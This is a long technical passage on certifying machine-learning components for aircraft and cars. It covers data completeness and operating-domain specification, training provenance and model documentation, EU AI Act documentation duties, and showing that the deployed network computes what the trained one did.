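EASA commissioned a two-year project on these questions from Airbus Protect and two partners, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than 15 factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data, and reviews over 80 publications and tools. The researchers tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding mid-air collisions (ACAS Xu).

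None of the methods could isolate the effect of even some of the factors. The MLEAP Consortium concludes that the methods' results remain "fuzzy" and need rigorous expert analysis, although they help to structure an assessment. Its experiments with speech data gave no helpful results. An applicant can therefore use these methods to find gaps in a data set, but has no accepted numerical measure to show that the data set is complete.

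The consortium recommends that engineers use the ODD to decide what data to collect, then use the trained model's mistakes to decide what to add. Examining those mistakes is often the only way to learn that the data were inadequate, although in conventional development it would be suspicious to revise a requirement after seeing what the code does.

### Deriving the component's domain

Counting is only useful if the list of attributes is right. Because EASA gives little guidance on how to derive it, Werner developed a method at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). It has five steps:

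1. Write a concept of operations, which describes the users, their goals and typical scenarios, including some outside the system's intended conditions.
2. Turn this into a table of operating conditions for the system, marking each condition as included or excluded.
3. Divide the system into functions and identify those that learned components will perform.
4. Derive an ODD for each learned component, by selecting the relevant attributes, converting them into what the component receives, and adding the properties of the sensors.
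5. Use the ODD to help choose the network's inputs.

Werner applied the method to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance program that uses the same simplified horizontal and vertical systems as the safety-net study. The whole system operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the vertical network only needs the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network covers up to the next 60 seconds, so the relevant difference is at most 10,000 feet in either direction. A reviewer can check this link between system and component by repeating the calculation.

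The table for each component has two additional columns, one for the distribution of each attribute's values and one for the sensor that supplies them. If a camera or receiver changes, engineers can see which attributes the change affects. The table cannot express conditions that involve several attributes, such as a speed limit that applies only under certain flight rules, so it may include combinations that never occur.

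Werner compares the result with the MLEAP Consortium's ODD for ACAS Xu, which has six attributes. Werner counts 16 attributes in the new ODD for the horizontal system, although the published table has 18 rows. The added attributes include how quickly the aircraft can turn, which affects the best instruction to give, and the type of the other aircraft. If the ODD didn't specify that type, the data set could include helicopters.

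Werner also criticises the consortium's version for omitting the distributions that EASA requires. But the new table gives distributions only for attributes that never vary. It leaves the column blank for the other 11 because their distributions depend on data that the team has yet to collect. The table also sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, following earlier research, although this is unrealistic. The method fully met eight of the 11 EASA requirements that Werner considered and partly met the other three.

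### How car companies specify data

Published standards list many of the operating conditions for collision avoidance, but companies that build driving systems have much less to start from. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry, followed by a workshop with 25 participants to discuss the results. One interviewee's team specified in text documents how much data to collect and how it should be distributed. The companies had no common measure of variety, so they could not easily tell when their data was varied enough.

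*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same interviews for problems with requirements. One interviewee could estimate from a system's functional requirements how accurate it had to be, but not how precise the annotations had to be. Another asked how anyone could measure whether a data set contained enough children and enough variety among them. The lane-centring study likewise derived figures for the network's accuracy, recall and precision, but none for the images or labels needed to achieve them.

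Inconsistent labels caused more trouble than imprecise ones. An interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that the same object could have different classes in different images because hundreds of annotators had interpreted the instructions differently. Workshop participants ranked consistency as the most important annotation problem, and nobody voted for pixel precision. The ranking is weak evidence, since consistency received only about five of 31 votes, one more than several other topics. Some instructions also didn't specify whether annotators should guess or mark an object as unclear.

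The problems persisted a few years later. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 participants from six companies and four research organisations in 19 interviews. They found ambiguous and inconsistent annotation requirements, difficult rare cases, frequent changes and a lack of money and staff. Annotators were unsure, for example, whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Companies generally kept their guidelines under version control and revised them with feedback from annotators, but participants also described changes that reached annotators without updated documentation. One participant said that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling the data properly would have.

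These studies are good evidence that practitioners struggle to specify data, but they do not measure how much this degrades the resulting networks. The two 2023 papers also draw on the same interviewees, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Heyn and colleagues found that companies often discover the ODD during development. They test the function, find conditions it cannot handle and add limitations until the remaining risks are acceptable. Werner was unsure whether EASA allows an applicant to base an ODD on collected data, and chose to work only from the system downwards. Narrowing the ODD is reasonable if another part of the system handles the excluded conditions. If a team instead defines the ODD as whatever its data contain, the data set will always pass the completeness check, so the check cannot detect missing data.

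### Whether coverage gives confidence

A SAFECOMP reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirement. This objection applies even when the ODD is good and the data set covers it, because coverage is a property of the data, not of the network that must meet the requirement. Two teams could train a good network and a useless one on the same images, and their trace tables from requirement to data would be identical.

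In the six-attribute example, the five images of wheelchair users in snow count as full coverage of that pair but make up only 0.01% of the terms in the average loss. A network could get all five wrong and still have a low average loss. In conventional development, a programmer is supposed to implement every low-level requirement, however rarely it applies. Training gives rare cases little weight unless engineers repeat those examples or increase their share of the loss.

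One reply is that coverage, like ordinary trace links, can help a reviewer find what is missing, even though neither proves compliance. For example, a network might learn to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If its developers had listed the animal and the background as attributes, they could have seen from a table of animal and background pairs that the data had too few huskies in snow and too few wolves without it, before training the network.

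*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a data set with greater coverage led to a better-performing model. This is some evidence for collecting varied data, but a better model may still fall short of its required recall.

Comparing the coverage of two data sets gives more useful information about behaviour. *Systematic Training and Testing* also describes a measure of the proportion of combinations in one set that are absent from another. A value of 0 means that every combination in the test set also appears in the training set, and a value of 1 means that none does. Engineers can then examine the network's results on test inputs that contain combinations missing from the training set.

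The reviewer's objection still holds if coverage is treated as sufficient evidence. Coverage is more convincing as one condition among several, as in the FAA's list of six characteristics. Engineers have reason to doubt the network in conditions missing from the data, but where the data covers a condition, they know only that the network had some examples to learn from.

### Conditions nobody listed

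Coverage can reveal a gap only after someone has listed the attribute involved. Suppose the team's images cover all 1,440 combinations, but none shows a person under an open umbrella, which hides the head and changes the outline. If nobody listed umbrellas, coverage is 100%. Adding "umbrella" as an attribute with two values, open or not, increases the number of pairs from 181 to 223, and coverage of pairs falls to 91% although the data have not changed.

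Werner's tables have the same limitation. They treat any unlisted attribute as irrelevant, and developers must then validate this assumption. To find missing attributes, Werner recommends following the signal from the object to the sensor and noting everything that could affect it. An engineer who did this for light travelling from a pedestrian to a camera might well think of umbrellas, along with windscreens and spray. Werner also suggests searching standards and data sets from similar projects. In the PYCASX case, an existing data set for the vertical system contained only four attributes, all of which the team had already found.

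Representative sampling can capture conditions that are missing from written requirements because their author never considered them. If cars collect images at random from the conditions in which people will drive them, some of the images will include umbrellas. A condition present in one image per thousand would appear about 50 times in 50,000 images. The network could learn from these images, and engineers who examined its mistakes might notice what the mistakes had in common. But this depends on random collection, and a team that drives only in a dry summer will get very few umbrellas. Even with perfect sampling, a condition present in one image per million has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a set of 50,000.

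EASA also describes a way to compare data sets without listing attributes. A program called a distribution discriminator estimates the probability that data come from the expected distribution. It needs no labels, so a team could use it to compare its training images with new ones from the road. To check that the program works, however, the team must think of some unusual conditions itself and give the program examples from outside the distribution. One person Habibullah and colleagues interviewed expected cars to encounter situations that no one could predict, and doubted that neural networks would handle them as well as human drivers do.

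## Recording how a model was produced

A model's provenance is the record of which data, code, settings and decisions produced it. An assessor can use it to find out which images a team used to train a particular network, which even a complete list of operating conditions doesn't show. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) separate the provenance of the data from that of the model in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*. For the data, they list the source, the collection method, whether the data are real or synthetic, and every cleaning or labelling step with its date and the person who did it. For the model, they list the training settings, the code and its libraries, the execution logs and the architectures the developers compared.

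Provenance records where a model came from, whereas a requirement trace shows why it is the way it is. For the speed warning, a version-control system might show that an engineer changed 346 to 344 on 3 March, while the trace to the high-level requirement shows why the number should be 344.

A record of how a model was produced and a record of why it is fit for use can each exist without the other. For example, a team might archive everything used to train a pedestrian detector, so that anyone who repeats the training gets exactly the same weights. But if a script moved every label 40 pixels to the left before training, the network will draw its boxes beside the pedestrians and meet none of its requirements. The archive helps engineers find the faulty script, but it does not justify using the network.

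The second team's detector has to find 95% of pedestrians and finds 96% in an independent test. A disk failure then destroys the training record. The link from the requirement to the test result remains, but the team can no longer prove that the test images were not in the training set, unless testers took the images after training ended. If someone later finds wrong labels in a public data set, the team also can't tell whether its network was trained on them. Provenance therefore does not link a requirement to the weights, though some of the test evidence depends on it.

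### What determines the weights

The record of a training run needs to include at least everything that determines the final weights. Aravantinos and Diehl observe that projects typically scatter the learning configuration, with some settings in the code and the loss function in a separate file. They recommend keeping the configuration in central files.

| Part of the record | What it has to include |
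|---|---|
| Training data | The exact version of the inputs and labels, and the preprocessing |
| Architecture | The layers and how they connect |
| Learning configuration | Loss function, step size, stopping rule, random seeds, versions of software and hardware |
| Starting weights | The weight file, if training starts from an existing network |

Aravantinos and Diehl also consider it essential to trace the data to their sources, including the sensors' calibration and driver versions. Those details matter if a team wants to collect more images like the stored ones, but they do not affect a rerun on the stored images.

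A rerun may still produce different weights. Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the examples, and recording the seeds lets a team repeat those choices. Seeds do not control rounding, however. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the single-precision format common in machine learning, the numbers that can be stored near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1.

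A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and some of its routines do not fix the order. The resulting rounding differences are usually tiny, but each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so they can grow over many thousands of steps. A software update or a different processor can also change which routine does the calculation. The main training frameworks have settings that force a repeatable order. These settings often slow training, and they do not guarantee the same result on other hardware.

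A team has to keep the weight file itself, because test results for that file do not automatically apply to a network produced by rerunning the training. Two networks with the same average accuracy can fail on different images. The team also has to keep the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file, to identify the network that testers examined.

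Reruns are still useful as a check on the record. If the original network found 96% of pedestrians and five reruns find between 95% and 97%, the record accounts for the performance, even though all six weight files differ. If the reruns find only 91%, either the record is missing something or the original result was due to chance. Vonderhaar and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can guarantee that a model's demonstrated behaviour isn't an outlier unless others can get similar results.

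### Provenance as a requirement

Vonderhaar and colleagues use provenance to verify interpretability, which they define as people's ability to understand the patterns in a model's data. A customer can easily require a model to be interpretable, but engineers have no agreed way of measuring whether it is. The study therefore breaks the requirement down until it reaches statements that a tester can check:

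1. The development pipeline shall provide interpretations of predictions.
2. The development artefacts shall be traceable.
3. The pipeline shall save provenance.
4. The pipeline shall save the training set, the test set, the preprocessing steps and the fitted function (four separate requirements in the study).

The first experiment used linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Vonderhaar and colleagues repeated the steps in the saved record using Microsoft Excel. They removed the empty data points, standardised the input, calculated the line and got the same function as the original program.

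In the second experiment, a classifier used features such as age, education and weekly working hours to predict whether a person had a high income. The researchers could not simulate this model from its record. They also saved the selected features and a set of counterfactual explanations, which are changes to an input that would reverse the prediction. With enough of these explanations, a developer can map roughly where the model's prediction changes.

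A tester can check the lowest-level requirements by opening a file, which is an improvement on "shall be interpretable". But passing those checks is weak evidence that a model meets the top-level requirement. A team could save the same four items for a pedestrian detector without making its weights any easier to understand. The spreadsheet worked because a straight line is simple and the standard method of fitting one has a single answer. Neither experiment tested whether anyone other than the researchers understood the model.

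Vonderhaar and colleagues also found no available tool that could track everything they needed. The provenance software in their study, yProv4ML, had to store the preprocessing steps as model parameters, which they call incorrect.

### Tracing trial and error

The minimum record determines one training run, but it doesn't include the engineers' reasons for choosing that architecture or step size. They usually make these choices by trial and error, continuing until the results stop improving. Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing these decisions, on the grounds that a reviewer can understand an engineer's decision even when nobody can understand the weights.

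In one proposed scheme, a team stores every version of the network and links each one to its predecessor. The team also chooses a single metric for the whole project and links each new version to the previous version's score, so that a reviewer can check whether the change was an improvement. The metric should reflect the network's function. For example, mistaking a car for a pedestrian might be acceptable, but not the reverse. If the team changes the metric during the project, it has to recheck the whole chain of versions.

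An invented record for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Version | Built from | Change | Reason | Pedestrians found in validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Small standard network | Starting point | 84% |
| 2 | 1 | Twice as many layers | Version 1 missed distant people | 89% |
| 3 | 2 | Training images made darker at random | Version 2 missed people at dusk | 88% |
| 4 | 2 | Larger loss for a missed pedestrian | Too many misses overall | 91% |

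This departs from conventional traceability, which does not depend on how a team reached the final artefacts. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that their scheme is a big hindrance for practitioners, but argue that machine-learning researchers themselves recognise unexplained claims of improvement as a problem, and that the scheme is much easier to apply than current methods of explaining networks. One SAFECOMP reviewer called the scheme an excellent combination of design and testing traceability, while another complained that the paper neither specified nor evaluated a metric.

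"Better than the last version" is also a weak justification. If the validation set contains 1,000 pedestrians, a rise from 91.0% to 91.2% means the network found two more people, which could easily be chance. Version 4 could also find more pedestrians overall than version 2 but fewer wheelchair users, and a single metric may not show that loss. Even after many improvements, a network may still fall short of its requirement.

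A record of how a model was produced is useful for counting how many versions the team tried. Suppose a team trains 50 versions, each of which would find 90% of pedestrians in the long run, and tests them all on the same 1,000 pedestrians. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically score about 92%, with the extra two percentage points due to luck. An assessor who knows about all 50 versions can allow for this when judging the score. The team therefore needs to record the versions it rejected as well as those that led to the final model.

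Aravantinos and Diehl point out that developers can hide those failures. A developer could deliver the last version and claim that it was, by chance, the first. To prevent this, a project could require every chain to start from a catalogue of simple networks, but the developer could still link the first version directly to the last. The project could then restrict the size of each change, for instance to one added layer. This limit might rule out good designs, because some networks only show a benefit after engineers have added several layers.

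Newer tools make a record harder to falsify. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several, including AIBoMGen, which signs a record of the data, environment and hashes during training, and AICert, which uses security hardware to bind a model to its training configuration and data. A signed record is good evidence that a particular run took place, but it can't rule out other, unrecorded runs on a different computer. If developers chose the model from many runs because it scored best on the test set, that score is likely to be too high. Testing the chosen model on fresh data reduces this bias.

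Aravantinos and Diehl's other objection is commercial. Several companies usually share the development of a car or an aircraft, and a supplier's record of what it tried and rejected might reveal its production secrets. A customer might therefore get the network and its test results without that record.

### Documents that travel with a model

Companies usually pass on a summary instead of the full record. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 as structured summaries of a trained model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. Datasheets and data cards similarly summarize a data set's origin, collection and representativeness. A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable inventory. Erfan and colleagues explain that it extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to identify products that contain a faulty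 component.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must prepare. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, this includes datasheets that describe the training methods and data sets. The datasheets cover the provenance of the data, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and cleaned. Providers must also document the use of pretrained systems from third parties.

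| Document | What it records | What a safety assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or data card | Origin, collection, labelling and contents of a data set | Which version trained which model; whether the data cover this product's ODD |
| Model card | Intended use, test conditions, scores, known limitations | The learning configuration; requirements to compare the scores with |
| Bill of materials for AI | Identity and version of the model, its data sets, licence, base model and links to other records | Evidence that the data are suitable and that the model performs well enough |
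| Annex IV documentation | Design, development, data, testing, risk management and monitoring after sale | The data and weights themselves; a link from each engineering requirement to a test |

When someone discovers a fault in a data set, a bill of materials is probably the most useful of these, because software can search thousands of bills of materials for the data set's name. It does little to help an assessor decide whether the data was a sensible choice. A model card helps more with that, but its author chooses which limitations to mention, and the intended use it describes may differ from the buyer's.

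Arief, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, argue that model cards and datasheets supply content without structure, because neither defines a chain that software could check, from requirement to metric to test result. Their tool, VNVSPEC, stores such chains and can generate the skeleton of an Annex IV file from them. A team using it writes its requirements first and produces the regulatory document from them, which reverses the usual order of work.

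### What European law requires, and when

Unlike the other documents, Annex IV has a legal purpose. Under the AI Act, the documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's general requirements for high-risk systems, on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A provider could meet these requirements without linking a limit it had set itself, such as a maximum of 94 consecutive frames without a detection, to any particular test.

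*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed these obligations because the standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety legislation. Smaller companies may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has not yet drawn up.

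The 2028 date is misleading for aircraft and road vehicles because the Act mostly does not apply to them directly. The amending regulation has moved machinery into the same group. Each sector's own rules are to incorporate corresponding requirements later. When the Commission writes new aviation rules, it must take the Act's requirements into account while respecting the sector's existing certification system. An aircraft manufacturer can therefore expect the substance of Annex IV to come through EASA's rules, whereas a medical device manufacturer will have to comply with the Act itself.

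A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared. The rest are still in development.

The draft on logging and documentation is Part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN sent it to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026 and gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. It might be published sooner, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the final vote if the comment stage has a positive outcome. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version.

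The draft defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history, including how people specified, developed, verified and operated it. This is much closer to provenance than to requirements traceability. A note adds a narrower meaning for the Act's article on logging, which is that an authority must be able to reconstruct from the logs whether the system operated within its intended purpose and in conformity with the version on the market. Most of the draft deals with this narrower meaning. Technical documentation and instructions for use share a single page, so the standard is unlikely to give providers much detail on how to write an Annex IV file.

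### How complete the documents are

Erfan and colleagues measured how completely models are documented on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. They used an existing tool to generate a bill of materials from the public page of each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and recorded which fields the tool could fill.

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
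| Link to a version-control system | 58.7% |
| Data sets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |

By this measure, at most a quarter of the models had both a named data set and training settings, and the minimum record requires far more than a name. The average completeness score of 54 out of 100 overstates how well the models' production was documented, because the tool gives 20 points for fields such as the format version and serial number. Every bill of materials contained these fields, and they are unrelated to how the model was trained.

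Some of the lowest figures are probably due more to the tool than to the documents. The tool found no intended use or performance metric for any of the 97,940 models. Yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 model cards from the same site, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular ones. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The figures for data sets and settings could also be too low, since an author may describe both in ordinary prose that the tool misses.

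The sample of 18 has the opposite bias, because popular models tend to have better documentation. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found this association for both model cards and data cards. It also found that data sets with crowdsourced labels had less complete cards, and suggests that coordinating many annotators may be the reason. For these data sets in particular, an assessor would want to know who followed which instructions.

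In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards and found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) draws on that study and others to argue that documentation still serves model developers better than the people who build on their models.

The completeness of a model card also gives an assessor little evidence of how well the model works. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the comprehensiveness of model cards with the models' measured performance and found only a weak positive correlation.

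All of these studies examined public models, and about 84% of the models in the largest study generate text. The studies are poor evidence about the private records of companies that follow ISO 26262 or DO-178C, where assessors can demand missing documents. The car-industry interviews about labelling instructions showed that private projects have gaps too. A provenance record could name the fifth edition of the instructions when some annotators had used the fourth, and checking only that the field was filled in would not reveal the error.

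### Models with undisclosed training data

Public models matter to safety engineers because teams often start from one. A team might take a network that a supplier has trained on millions of general images, replace its last layers, and train the new ones to detect pedestrians. Aravantinos and Diehl's scheme cannot trace the intermediate steps in producing such a model, because the supplier's training was unrelated to detecting pedestrians. They leave this as an open problem.

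The problem is worse if the supplier won't disclose the data. The team can record the supplier's name, the version and hash of the weight file, and everything it did afterwards. This record identifies the starting model but doesn't show how the supplier trained it. Without the data, the team can't check the supplier's images against its ODD or inspect their labels.

The team also can't show that its test images are new to the network. If it tests its detector on street scenes from a public data set, the supplier may have trained on the same scenes, and the score could partly reflect memorization. The team's own records wouldn't reveal this, even if they show that its training and test sets are completely separate. The simplest remedy is to take new test pictures after the supplier has released the weights. These should also come from new places, because a new photograph of a junction in the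 training data may resemble an old one.

European law gives some buyers a right to information, with significant gaps:

- The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This does not cover suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model.
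- If a company turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to hand over documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may use its system in that way.
- Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them information about the type and provenance of the training data and how they curated it. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page reproduces this list. Most models under open-source licences are exempt.

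Even a supplier who meets all these duties may provide only a description of the training data. A description such as "licensed photographs and public web images" gives the data's type and origin, but an engineer could not tell from it whether the images include wheelchair users in snow. A supplier worried about trade secrets could let an independent assessor inspect the data on the supplier's premises and compare the data's hash with a signed training record. The assessor could then confirm particular facts, such as the absence of the buyer's test images, without giving the buyer a copy of the data.

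If the supplier refuses, the buyer can't meet EASA's learning objectives for the missing data and has to rely on tests of the finished component. Tests on new images can measure how often the detector fails in the conditions those images show, but they are unlikely to expose a flaw that appears only with a rare pattern. For example, the supplier's data might have trained the network to ignore anyone wearing a coat with a particular sticker. Reviewers would need to see the training data to find such a flaw, so a team that cannot accept the risk has to start from a network whose data it can inspect.

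## Showing that the deployed model is the trained model

Even a team with a complete training record has usually tested its network on a different system from the one that will fly or drive. Engineers train a network in a framework such as PyTorch or Keras, on powerful computers. The aircraft or car has a small computer with its own software, and several steps separate the two:

1. An exporter writes the trained network to a file in an exchange format.
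2. An optimiser rearranges the calculation, for instance by merging two layers.
3. Engineers may store the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time.
4. A code generator and a compiler turn the file into machine instructions.
5. The processor carries out the instructions with its own arithmetic units.

Each step between training and deployment can change the network's output. Semantics preservation means that the deployed program still computes what engineers verified that the trained model computes. If f₁(x) is the trained model's output for input x and f₂(x) is the deployed program's, exact preservation requires f₂(x) = f₁(x) for every input, down to the last bit. Approximate preservation requires |f₂(x) − f₁(x)| ≤ ε for every input, where ε is a stated error bound.

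*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) interprets the draft aviation standard ED-324 as requiring the exact form. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) argues that an approximate form is enough if the deployed model meets every performance limit that the trained model met.

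### How the numbers change

Because of rounding, the order of additions can affect a trained network's output, just as it can affect training. A layer may add hundreds of products, and the onboard processor may add them in a different order from the training framework. The resulting differences are usually tiny.

Storing weights with fewer bits has a larger effect. Suppose a tool stores weights between −1 and 1 as whole numbers of steps from −127 to 127, where each step is 1/127. A weight of 0.8137 is 103.34 steps, which the tool rounds to 103, so the deployed network uses 103/127, or about 0.8110.

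Now suppose a pedestrian detector ends by multiplying this weight by 0.615, and reports a pedestrian if the result is at least 0.5. The trained model gets 0.5004 and reports a pedestrian, but the deployed model gets 0.4988 and does not, although the weight changed by only a third of one percent. A real network has many rounded weights, whose errors partly cancel, and only inputs with scores close to the threshold are at risk of a different result.

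Rounding also limits what a mathematical proof about a network establishes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that tools in the main verification competition are supposed to treat networks as if they computed with real numbers. Their proofs therefore apply to an idealised network, and engineers need a further argument that the results hold for the deployed program. The paper proposes translating the network into C code and verifying that code instead.

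### The machine-learning model description

In the W-shaped process, the learning V produces the machine-learning model description, which is the input to the implementation V. The description contains the network's operations and their settings, the order in which data flow between the operations, and the weights. The loss function and the learning rate (the step size in training) are not needed to calculate an output, so they belong in the provenance record instead.

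Programmers work from this description as they would from low-level requirements, so it has to be detailed enough for them to write the code without guessing. Gauffriau and colleagues show how easily it can fall short, using max pooling, a layer that shrinks an image by keeping the largest number in each small block. Take 2 × 2 blocks and this image:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
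| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Three rows don't divide into blocks of two, so the software adds a border that never counts as the maximum. With its "same" setting, Keras adds the border on the right and at the bottom, which gives 5, 6, 8, 9. PyTorch, with a border of one, adds it on all four sides, which gives 1, 3, 7, 9. Both results are 2 × 2, so the next layer accepts either without an error. A programmer who reads only "max pooling with padding" could choose the wrong version, and three of the four numbers would change.

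Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in a description:

| Level | What the description fixes | What two programs that follow it could still do differently |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical functions, on real numbers | Use 32-bit or 8-bit numbers |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is out of range | Add the same numbers in a different order |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations for functions such as exponentials | Round intermediate results at different points |
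| SL3 | The hardware that performs each operation, and how it rounds | Nothing, because the outputs are identical |

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is the most widely used exchange format. Valot and colleagues find that it more or less reaches SL0, although some operators lack critical details. It does not reach SL1 because it does not define what happens when a result is out of range. For example, the largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so one program might calculate 127 + 1 as 127 and another as −128.

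The ONNX format also keeps changing. By 2023 it had gone through 18 operator sets and 217 updates to existing operators, according to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023). An ONNX file identifies the operator set it uses, so a programmer can look up the matching definitions, but this doesn't help if those definitions omit the detail. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) still describes the meaning of ONNX models as informal and constantly evolving.

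### A budget for error

A team could avoid having to show that the deployed model matches the trained one by repeating every test on the target computer. It could instead copy the training framework's arithmetic bit for bit, but Valot and colleagues call this very costly, and the copy would match only one version of the framework. They report that an earlier project tried exact replication for ACAS Xu and found it expensive.

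Their own method uses the trained model's spare performance. Take the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's outputs and the correct answers. If deployment moves no output by more than ε, then

error of deployed model ≤ error of trained model + ε

One of their networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its mean absolute error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so ε could be up to 0.017. Engineers calculate such a margin for every metric and use the smallest.

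This divides the work into two checks. The people who trained the model compare its outputs with the correct answers, using a slightly stricter limit than the real one. The implementation engineers then run the trained and deployed models on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which requires no labels.

For a classifier, the acceptable margin depends on how many inputs have scores near a decision threshold. If 12 of 10,000 test images have scores within 0.003 of the threshold, a score change of less than 0.003 can alter the classification of at most those 12, so accuracy can fall by at most 0.12 percentage points. Valot and colleagues calculate the lowest possible accuracy for a range of margins, then choose the largest margin they can accept.

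Valot and colleagues tested the method on the weight estimator and on a network that calculates loads on a helicopter. They exported both networks, which were Keras models with 32-bit weights, to ONNX. They then adjusted the files to suit the code generators, a step they say is always necessary. Two open-source generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, produced C code for the load network. Neither supported the main operation in the weight estimator, so engineers rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool that generates C. The C code ran on an embedded processor, and the reduced-precision versions ran on a server.

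| Version | Weight estimator: largest difference from trained model | Load network: largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit C code on embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Published margin | 0.008 | 0.015 |

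A 64-bit version of the weight estimator still differed from the trained model by 0.0000006. The extra precision didn't bring it much closer because the trained model rounds to 32 bits.

The published margins are too generous. The strictest metric for both networks was R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the model explains, which depends on the average squared error. Valot and colleagues' formula for how much that error can grow uses the model's bias, an average in which positive and negative errors can cancel, where it should use the mean absolute error. Suppose one output is 0.1 too high and another is 0.1 too low. The bias is zero, and the average squared error is 0.01. If deployment moves each output another 0.01 away from the correct answer, the average squared error rises to 0.0121, but the formula allows for only 0.0101.

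With the correct term, the published figures give a margin of about 0.003 for each network. The 32-bit code still passes easily because its differences are thousands of times smaller. The 16-bit floating-point version of the weight estimator had passed, but its difference is now too close to the margin to judge from rounded figures. The correction is also consistent with Valot and colleagues listing the 14-bit load network as failing, even though its difference of 0.01 is below their published margin of 0.015.

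The comparison covered 4,288 inputs for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the load network, so a larger difference could occur on some other input. If the 4,288 were a random sample of operational inputs, engineers could be 95% confident that the difference would exceed the margin on at most about 0.07% of such inputs. They could easily tighten this bound by running millions of unlabelled inputs. Valot and colleagues suggest that the model description should include both the margin and the permitted probability of exceeding it. They leave a proof of the margin to future work, and doubt that EASA's guidance is right to limit this check to the test set.

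### Formats, code generators and accelerators

Gauffriau and colleagues chose another exchange format, NNEF (Neural Network Exchange Format), because it has a public and almost complete definition of what each operation means. NNEF describes the network's structure in a readable text file that includes every setting, such as the padding on each side. It did not formally define how a program should execute a series of operations, so Gauffriau and colleagues added a definition using Petri nets, diagrams in which an operation can start only when all its inputs are available.

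A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is trying to fix ONNX's lack of precision. Its members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA, a French aerospace research centre. Jenn's 2026 conference talk, *SONNX*, discussed ONNX's limitations for certification and the group's plan for a safety-related profile, a restricted and more precise version of the format.

The group's first results cover a small set of operators. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public collection of its specifications and proofs, describes each operator in words, formulas and examples. One formal specification gives the operator's mathematical meaning, and a second defines an implementation, including all the design choices. Proof software checks that the implementation matches the mathematical specification, and another tool extracts C code from the implementation. The proof covers only the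 implementation, so engineers still have to justify relying on the extraction tool and the compiler.

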